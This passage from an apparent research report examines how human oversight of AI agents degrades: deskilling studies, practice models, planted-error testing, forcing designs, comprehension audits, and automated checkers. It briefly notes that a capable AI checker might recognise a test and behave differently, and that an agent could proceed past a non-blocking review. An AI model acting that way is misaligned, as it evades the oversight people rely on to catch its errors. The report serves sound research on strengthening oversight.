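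Taking the AI away helps distinguish these cases. A developer who trusted the agent will probably find the fault when asked to look for it alone, while the other two will not. Accountability may be enough for the first developer, but the others need practice or teaching. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) similarly distinguishes a reviewer who defers to an aid from one whose skills have declined, and both from an expert who has lost track of the current situation.

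Some of the evidence people cite for skill loss shows only that people didn't use a skill. In the British breast screening study that Sánchez describes, readers using the AI missed cancers that they could find without it, so they still had the skill.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months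 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed about a fifth of the people they would previously have identified. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Most of the doctors' detection rates fell, so a few weak performers don't explain the decline.

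But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, although the data are also consistent with a rise or fall of nearly half. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

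In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors had reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. This may be sensible while the AI is running, but it is unsafe if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

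Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

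| Doctors | Detection rate before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. That range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Polish estimate's own range, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps the Norwegian one, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

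Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If that explains the difference, the Polish doctors had probably picked up a habit of searching less rather than lost their skill. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because people who oversee an AI system don't usually stop using it.

The Norwegian trial may also have missed a real loss of skill. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, and if they mostly ignored it, it can't have replaced much of their practice. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, but an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and others, which found no decline in unaided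 detection after AI was introduced.

### Learning with AI

Evidence that people fail to acquire skills when they use AI comes from experiments with learners. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI use in these experiments impaired the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. According to Gan and Gan, the results varied with how the developers used the AI, so some ways of using it may do less harm to learning.

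Someone reviewing an agent's work has to read and debug code. But people who learn one library badly may catch up later, and the experiments don't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a similar result from a 2025 study by Bastani and others. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it. When they lost access, they scored below classmates who had never used it. A company that judges trainees only by the work they produce with AI could therefore mistake the weaker ones for the stronger.

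Kosmyna and others (2025) studied essay writing. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, people who relied on language models remembered less of their work, felt less ownership of it and were less mentally engaged. The study's recordings of electrical activity in the brain showed less connectivity in people who used a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as initial evidence of a cognitive drawback.

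Memory, ownership and connectivity are weak evidence of skill. Anyone who writes less of an essay will probably remember less of it and feel less like its author, and lower connectivity may only mean that the person was doing less at the time. How well people can judge an essay afterwards without help matters more for oversight, and none of the three measures tests that.

### How much practice maintains a skill

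Singh and colleagues model how much practice is needed to prevent a loss. Their worker is less productive than the AI and takes an active part in a share h of cases. Skill fades at a rate γ in cases left to the AI and grows at a rate φ in cases where the worker is involved and the AI fails. If the AI fails in a share p of cases, skill holds steady when the gain, φph, equals the loss, γ(1 − h). This gives

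h = γ / (φp + γ).

Suppose working through one AI failure adds ten times as much skill as leaving one case to the AI removes (φ = 10γ). If the AI fails in 10% of cases, a worker who takes part in 50 out of 100 will meet five failures on average. These add 50 units of skill and the 50 cases left to the AI remove 50, so skill stays level at h = 50%. If the AI fails in only 1% of cases, the worker must take part in 91 out of 100 to keep their skill level.

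The model makes no allowance for learning from the AI's successes, although a developer who works out why a correct program is correct surely learns something. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, relaxes this assumption. If checking a correct output teaches m times as much as working through a failure, the required share becomes

h = γ / (φ(p + m(1 − p)) + γ).

The table shows the required share for φ = 10γ.

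| Failure rate (p) | Only failures teach (m = 0) | Correct outputs teach a tenth as much (m = 0.1) | Correct outputs teach half as much (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 17% |

Whenever m is below 1, the worker needs more practice as the AI becomes more reliable, but the increase can be slight. If the worker learns even a tenth as much from correct outputs as from failures, they never have to take part in more than about half of the cases.

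Bauer applies the formula to several occupations. With m at zero, software developers whose AI fails 30% of the time must take part in 75% of cases, and radiologists whose AI fails 10% of the time must take part in 92%. If m is 0.5, the radiologists' figure falls to 67%. Bauer chose the learning and fading rates for plausibility and did not estimate them. He based the fading rate for radiology partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, but noted that other researchers dispute its causal interpretation and that it needed a correction to restore an omitted variable.

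Bauer expects m, which reflects how much people learn from checking AI output, to be close to zero because radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But that experiment measured how well they judged images while seeing the AI's suggestions, not what they learned from checking them, so it is poor evidence about m. Bauer calls m the most valuable quantity to measure.

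The value of m matters for the claim that oversight degrades the overseer's skill. Singh and colleagues define taking part to include close review as well as hands-on work. If people learn a good deal from checking correct work, careful oversight is itself practice, and only overseers who have stopped checking will lose their skill.

The formula may be too optimistic in another way, because a reviewer is unlikely to learn from an error that nobody notices. If the reviewer catches only a share q of errors and learns only from those, pq replaces p. At a 10% error rate and with m at zero, a reviewer who catches half of the errors would have to take part in 67% of cases instead of 50%.

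### Why an employer might let skills fade

Employers decide how much of this practice workers get. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm that values skill only as a backup for AI failures involves workers less when it expects fewer failures. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm therefore has less reason to provide practice, even though workers need more of it. Competition for staff can change this, because workers may prefer jobs that build their skills.

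Gan and Gan reach a similar result for organisations that use an automated checker alongside human reviewers. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest checker. But the organisation with the best checker stops giving its reviewers routine practice, so when the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once.

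The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it lowers their expected costs, so a warning about deskilling would not change their minds. A promise to retrain people after a failure doesn't protect the work those people review in the meantime. If training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose a tenth of their skill each period, they must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real organisation.

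### Whether people will adapt

People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about AI agents. If so, the studies describe a transition period, and companies that redesign work in response to them may be solving a problem that would have gone away on its own.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to this objection. First, search engines return results for a person to evaluate, while agents take actions that the person must authorise, so the person has to follow a multi-step plan as it unfolds. Second, user reports of declining attention and ability are accumulating, and the brain recordings from the essay study fit them. Third, agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, makes a similar comparison with the calculator, which took a generation to dull mental arithmetic,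 whereas AI is changing expert work within months.

The point about speed is the most persuasive, because what a user learns about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next. The users' reports are weaker evidence, since people in the middle of a change can't tell whether its effects will last. Adapting to agents will be harder than adapting to search engines because the two differ, but people may still manage it.

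The objection is also stronger against some effects than others. With experience, people may learn when to distrust an agent, using skills they already have, but experience of delegating won't restore a skill they no longer practise or teach them one they never learned. People may also adapt by giving up a skill for good, as many did with long division. That did little harm because calculators almost never get a sum wrong, so nobody has to oversee them.

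### Whether oversight needs the skills that decline

Gan and Gan define the ability that matters for oversight as detecting a particular kind of error without the usual automated check. People can keep that ability without continuing to do every task through which they learned it. For example, a developer who has forgotten how to write a command from memory may still recognise that it would delete a folder, but one who can no longer work out what a program does is a much worse overseer.

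By this standard, Shen and Tamkin measured relevant skills and Kosmyna and others mostly did not. The Polish study came close because it measured how well doctors find adenomas unaided, but someone overseeing the AI has to find the adenomas that it misses. The doctors' oversight suffered less than the headline figure suggests if the adenomas they stopped finding were mostly ones the AI finds easily, and more if they were mostly ones it also misses.

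Research on pilots suggests that oversight may depend on the skills most likely to fade. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Casner and others, in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Earlier research on unused skills found that cognitive ones fade faster than physical ones, and people who oversee software use almost no physical skills. Long experience may not protect them either. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flying experience did.

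Overseers may also gain skills that a test of unaided work would not detect, such as knowing where a particular agent tends to fail. The studies of doctors and learners compare people who have used AI with people who haven't, or the same people before and after, but they don't compare careful overseers with careless ones. A developer who reads every change an agent makes may be learning from it, while a colleague who approves changes unread may be forgetting how to program. A study that puts them both in the "AI" group would report only their average.

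## Trials of measures to improve or replace human review

If reviewers miss errors because of the conditions they work in, better conditions should help them catch more. Airports, hospitals and laboratories have tested this idea, though mostly on work that doesn't involve AI agents.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners look for bombs, which hardly any passenger carries. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. The technique makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback and records how many they find. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports add rewards or penalties.

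In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. Screeners found a larger share of the images over the period, and the differences between screeners shrank. They may have improved through experience and training, or come to recognise the images, but the data can't separate these explanations.

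Covert tests, in which people try to get real prohibited items past the X-ray, measure screeners' performance better than planted images do. In 1,184 covert tests, the screeners found 79% of the items. They scored higher on planted images, so planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. But screeners who did well on planted images also tended to do well on covert tests, so the images still help identify weak reviewers.

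The screeners' 79% is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, but the two jobs differ in many ways. Screeners are trained specialists, they usually leave the X-ray position after about 20 minutes, and they know that the airport monitors their detection. The study had no group working without planted images, so it can't show how much the images contributed to the 79%.

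Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners needs about 100 planted images each, and that a decision with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, needs roughly 160 to 320. At the airport's rate of planting, a developer would have to answer about 3,400 approval requests to meet 100 planted commands. Feedback can also mislead screeners who only ever meet planted threats, because they may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. Frequent covert tests can counter this by giving them reason to expect other threats.

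### Making people think before they see the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of the three designs, in which they decided alone before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to ask for it.

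| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that make people think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |

When the AI was wrong, thinking first more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people working without AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did about equally well, so the benefit didn't depend on committing to an answer.

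Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, the thinking designs appear to have reduced accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, though this could be due to chance. If the same loss occurred with a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, these designs would be worthwhile only if missing an error did a few hundred times as much harm as rejecting a good suggestion. That could easily be true if the error deleted a database, but not if it only produced a clumsy sentence.

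Participants also found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one researcher's view that users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, although professionals in fields such as medicine may tolerate more. Developers can easily abandon such a design because many coding tools let them turn off approval requests.

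Later results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final judgment, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both, and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans. It did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than the group that answered no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful than the questions about assumptions.

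The evidence from medicine is no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found that clinicians scored 82% when they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's and 85% when they saw the AI's first, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. The trial measured overall diagnostic performance, so forming an opinion first might still have helped when the AI was wrong.

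Thinking through a problem before seeing the AI's answer can help only reviewers who can reach a sound judgment alone. About half of the people in the meal experiment could do so on the questions the AI got wrong. A developer reviewing a long program would also have to work out a solution before looking at the agent's, losing most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Sending people the riskiest cases

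Employers can also change which cases people review. In MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, an AI system scored the cancer risk of each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two, the usual number, read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images.

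The new arrangement cut the reading workload by 44% and found a larger share of cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. AusDoc's headline overstates the findings. The plausible range for cancers that appeared between screening rounds runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did.

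If the AI scored a mammogram with cancer too low, one radiologist read it instead of two, and may have read it less carefully. The totals don't show how many cancers screening missed this way, but they suggest that gains elsewhere made up for any such losses. They also don't separate the effect of reassigning the radiologists from the effect of the AI's help with detection. A radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas if a company requires human approval for only a few of an agent's actions, no one reviews the rest.

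*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving agents more authority one type of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. A reviewer's refusal must also block the action, because the agent can still go ahead if the review only records an objection.

A simple calculation supports reserving approval for risky actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a filter sends 100 to a reviewer, including nine of the dangerous ones. About one in 11 of the actions the reviewer sees is then dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 without the filter. If the reviewer catches 84% of those nine, the rate at which Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers found targets when a tenth of images contained one, the reviewer stops about 7.6 of the ten dangerous actions while reading only 1% of all actions.

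But the closest test found no improvement in people's judgment. When Yan's participants saw only the actions that a model had referred to them, they had less to review but blocked no larger a share of the harmful ones than people who reviewed everything. This kind of filter also depends on identifying which actions to refer. Deletions, payments and emails are easy to list in advance, but an edit that introduces a subtle fault into a payment system looks like any other edit.

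### Untested measures for overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues list measures for people who oversee AI agents, but they tested none of these measures and leave evaluation to future research. For four of the main measures, the only evidence is indirect or comes from other settings.

| Measure | How it would work | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Overseers must stop after a set time | Breaks improve performance in many attention tasks |
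| Rotation | Overseers switch tasks, or alternate between working with and without AI | Airports rotate screeners, but Buser and colleagues did not test its effect |
| Role separation | The overseer gains nothing from approving the work | People who only monitored a simulated aircraft's gauges caught more failures than people who also had to fly it |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Claude Code users reject whole plans more often than single requests |

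Breaks might have to be frequent. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The decline was only 2% at first but sped up as the shift went on.

Role separation and batch review also have drawbacks. A separate overseer has no reason to rush an approval, but doesn't know what the user meant by an ambiguous instruction. Batch review interrupts people less, but they see the agent's actions only after it has taken them, so this method is safe only when the agent works on a copy or the company can undo the changes. Reviewers may also read a large batch more superficially, as they seem to do with large pull requests.

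The inventory also includes ways to detect failing oversight. An employer could check whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. They expect breaks, rotation, role separation and planted errors to keep working even when an overseer's judgment has declined, because they don't depend on the overseer noticing the decline. That is a sensible reason to try them before training people to monitor their own attention.

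### Explain the work or stop

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to develop AI. An auditor, preferably from outside the company, chooses an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. The people responsible must explain it in a meeting at short notice and answer questions without help from AI. They have to know how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally understands.

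At least one person must understand each important part. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

The proposal responds to how AI companies now work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes stages of AI adoption and says Anthropic has reached one where people manage development only by exception. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

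A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of audits would end in failure, 17 chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The number needed also depends on the auditors' skill. If a quarter of the work is poorly understood but auditors recognise only half of those cases, the company needs 35 audits instead of 17.

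Nobody has piloted comprehension audits, and their designers call the grading criteria immature. The experiments on accountability suggest that people check their work more carefully when they expect to justify it. But a team may explain a payment system well and still have missed a fault in it, so passing an audit doesn't show how many errors the team catches. The audits also deliberately limit a company to the amount of AI-written work its staff can understand. This gives a company racing its competitors a reason to weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access have a reason to agree.

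### Setting limits and automating the checks

A rival position is that people should decide in advance what an agent may do, such as which files it may change and how much money it may spend, and let automated checks enforce those limits instead of judging each action themselves. In the most automated stage that Cherny describes, hundreds or thousands of agents work at once while people set the direction and look only at exceptions.

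The best argument for this position is that it gives people work they can do well. They can take a week to write a limit, consult colleagues and revise it after a failure. An agent without a password for the live database can't use one to delete the data, however many requests its overseer has already answered that day. Automated checks don't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. People can also look for patterns across many decisions, and Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which has to be judged this way. However, they recommend doing this in addition to real-time review, not instead of it.

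The main objection is that someone must oversee the checker. If a person does it by reviewing the actions the checker allows, they have even less reason to stay alert, because dangerous actions are rarer among those. For example, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker stops 89% of those, only about one in 9,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous. If another AI oversees the checker, someone must oversee that AI too, and so on.

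The checker may also fail in the same cases as the system it checks. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues wrote that staff have "no choice" but to ask a second copy of a model to read the first copy's output. The second copy may catch a careless slip but is likely to share the first's misunderstandings. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. They note that even Recursive, a start-up that wants AI to improve itself automatically, acknowledges that safety is an open research problem.

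The regress is less serious than it sounds, because people can test a checker before use and don't have to watch it the way they watch an agent. They can test it on thousands of dangerous actions, with no deadline, and make those actions as common as they like. Human reviewers would be hard to test this way, because they would soon notice that dangerous actions were common and become more alert. A company that knows its checker misses 11% of dangerous commands can decide which further limits it needs.

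But such tests include only the dangers that people think of, and a capable AI checker might recognise a test and behave differently. The tests also can't reveal that a checker isn't running, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. Automated checking moves human oversight to decisions that people can make more carefully, but it still depends on people to discover when the checks have failed.

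### Whether better alignment would make oversight unnecessary

Some people expect the problem to disappear as developers learn to align AI systems, meaning to make them reliably do what people want. If alignment made errors rare enough, even missing nearly all of them would do little harm, and people might sensibly stop checking, as they have with calculators.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while companies already use agents whose mistakes can be costly. They also think failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with different and sometimes conflicting needs. And if alignment depends on training with human ratings, people still have to notice bad work, so alignment can't simply replace their judgment.

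Even if a developer made harmful errors rare, someone would have to verify it. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one harmful error per million actions, people would need to examine about three million representative actions and find no harmful errors, using a check that never misses one. Better theory or tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might provide other evidence. Until then, alignment can reduce the need for oversight, but developers will still need some oversight to learn by how much.

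### What the remedies imply for the structural claim

The trials support the modest claim that oversight degrades under present designs. Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to designs, and those who had to think first followed fewer wrong suggestions, so the design must have caused part of the failure. The failed measures are compatible with this claim because they may have changed the wrong condition. But if most well-chosen changes to working conditions failed, it would be harder to blame those conditions.

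The evidence is divided on the stronger claim that oversight degrades as systems improve unless spending on it rises. Planted images, slower decisions and audits all require money or time. In the MASAI trial, however, screening with AI found more cancers while radiologists did much less reading. That result counts against any general claim that safety requires more spending on human review. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves, because the trial compared screening with and without AI and couldn't show how improving an already good system affects readers.

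The strongest claim is that no arrangement can keep oversight reliable. Airport screeners found about four in five hidden items in a job where real threats are very rare, which is evidence against the claim, although a system that misses one in five is hardly reliable. Screeners can also recognise the items they are looking for, such as guns. None of the successful measures was tested on errors that reviewers lacked the knowledge to recognise, and more breaks or planted errors would probably not help with those. Limits and automated checks might still keep an AI system safe when reviewers cannot recognise its errors, but they would do so by replacing human review, so their success would not show that human review can work.

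## What evidence would test the structural claim

The structural claim is that better reviewers would also fail in the same job. To test it, researchers have to change both the reviewers and the conditions of review, but most trials of remedies change only the conditions.

### Predictions that could fail

Suppose a company's reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands that its coding agents propose. The failure may be structural, or the company may have the wrong reviewers. These explanations predict different results if the company replaces them.

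| Change | If the failure is structural | If the failure is individual |
|---|---|---|
| Errors become rarer | Even the best reviewers catch a smaller share | Careful reviewers catch about the same share |
| Workload rises or sessions get longer | Even the best reviewers catch a smaller share | Weak reviewers fall behind, strong ones keep up |
| The system outgrows its reviewers' abilities | Even the best reviewers miss more of its errors | Better qualified reviewers still find them |
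| The company hires better people or trains its staff | Catch rates rise a little | Catch rates rise a lot and stay high |

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. An average this low could mean that almost anyone would fail at the job or that the vendor recruited careless testers. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* reports a small experiment that varied both the people and the conditions. Forensic science trainees and novices missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when only half of the comparisons contained one. The two groups did not differ significantly, and there was no sign that rarity affected one more than the other. The structural explanation predicts this pattern, but the experiment tested no experts. Its estimates are also too imprecise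 to rule out that one group's odds of missing a target were half the other's.

The size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists. Ankolekar (2026), apparently referring to the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, writes that wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists "regardless of level of experience". The suggestions did mislead every group, but they misled the most experienced radiologists much less than the others.

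### An experiment on reviewers and conditions

A decisive experiment would compare each professional reviewer's performance under different conditions. It could use 120 developers who review coding agents' actions for a living, including some of the best that companies can hire. Each would work with errors planted in 5% and 0.5% of requests, and at 20 and 60 requests an hour, with the conditions in random order.

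Each reviewer has to stay with one pay scheme and one level of training, since training can't be undone. The researchers randomly assign each reviewer to a flat wage or a bonus for every planted error caught, and to ordinary preparation or an intensive course, which makes four groups of 30.

The planted errors should come from real incidents, and the software should stop a planted command from running even if the reviewer approves it. Before the experiment, specialists with plenty of time should grade how hard each error is to recognise. To test the effect of the capability gap, the experiment should include agents of different abilities and some errors that only a few specialists can find.

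To measure individuals reasonably well, each reviewer should meet about 50 planted errors under each of the four combinations of rarity and workload. When errors are rare, that takes 10,000 requests at each pace, which is 500 hours at the slower pace and 167 at the faster one. The whole programme takes about 730 hours per person, or roughly six months at 30 hours a week. That is long enough for trust in the agent to build up, and monthly tests without the agent would show whether reviewers' skills fade.

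At $60 an hour, the reviewers' time would cost about $5.3 million. A company could spend much less by planting errors in work its staff already review. For errors as rare as one in 10,000 requests, even this experiment could measure only the group's average, because comparing individuals would require each person to review half a million requests to see 50 errors.

### Dividing the variation between people and conditions

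The table shows three results that the experiment might produce. Each cell gives a reviewer's catch rate under easy conditions, then under hard ones.

| | Everyone declines | Nobody declines much | Mainly weaker reviewers decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reviewer | 95%, 35% | 95%, 90% | 95%, 90% |
| Typical reviewer | 85%, 25% | 65%, 60% | 85%, 50% |
| Weakest reviewer | 75%, 15% | 35%, 30% | 75%, 10% |
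| Variation due to conditions | 93% | 1% | 35% |
| Variation due to people | 7% | 99% | 48% |
| Variation due to conditions affecting people differently | 0% | 0% | 17% |

If every reviewer's score falls under hard conditions, the structural explanation is right. In that case, hard conditions lower the typical reviewer's score by 60 points, and replacing that person with the strongest reviewer recovers only 10. If nobody's score falls much, the individual explanation is right, because a better reviewer raises the score by 30 points while hard conditions lower it by only 5.

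If performance declines mainly among weaker reviewers, the company can solve its problem by hiring people like the strongest reviewer. This would count against the claim that better people would fail too, even though conditions explain a third of the variation.

The percentages also depend on how much the researchers let workload and reviewers vary, because more variation in either makes it look more important. A better measure is how much of the loss from hard conditions a company can recover through selection and training. Researchers could agree in advance that the structural explanation fails if these recover more than half of the loss. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but agreeing on it first stops either side from moving it later.

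Some of the differences between reviewers' scores will be due to luck. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run will typically score about seven points too high or too low on a sample of 50 errors. Researchers should therefore pick the strongest reviewers using one half of the planted errors and measure those reviewers' performance on the other half. Comparing group averages is easier. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, comparing the average scores of the 60 people who took the course and the 60 who did not would measure its effect to within about four points.

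Pay is a condition of the work, so if the bonus had a large effect, that would support the modest claim that present designs degrade oversight. It would also count against the claim that no arrangement can work. To test the claim that oversight degrades as systems improve unless spending rises, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with better agents and the same review budget. If the catch rate held steady, that claim would fail.

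### Better judgment or more suspicion

A reviewer who starts catching more errors may have become better at recognising them or just more suspicious. To tell which, researchers must also count false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, gives the standard formulas. If H is the share of errors a reviewer catches and F is the share of correct actions the reviewer blocks, then

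d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity is d′. The criterion is c, which is higher for a stricter reviewer.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (H) | Correct actions blocked (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After training, if only more suspicious | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
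| After training, if better at recognising errors | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |

A single accuracy score would be misleading here. If 1% of actions are harmful, the reviewer is right 97% of the time before training and 84% after becoming more suspicious, while someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best criterion. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least ten times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. An employer that has never decided how much worse a miss is than a needless refusal can't know whether its reviewers are too lenient.

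These measures can show whether expertise protects reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that expertise did not prevent an AI tool's design from shifting people's criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI overseers, explains that a detailed record of an AI's steps might make errors harder to catch or make an overseer more doubtful of everything. A designer would need to know which effect the record has before deciding how much of it to show.

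Small samples distort the results. If a reviewer catches all five planted errors, z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted. Five out of five then counts as a hit rate of 92%, and 50 out of 50 as 99%.

Researchers also need an agreed definition of an error before they can score an overseer's decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend this method to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses the example of a hiring system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The supplier's standard might class this as unfair, but an overseer could reasonably disagree, since inviting one more woman would remove the difference.

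### How many planted errors a test needs

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of no misses in n independent planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/m. So if a reviewer misses none of n planted errors, we can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. Each miss during the test raises the number of planted errors needed to establish the same limit.

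| Misses during the test | Planted errors needed to show a 99% catch rate | Planted errors needed to show a 99.9% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

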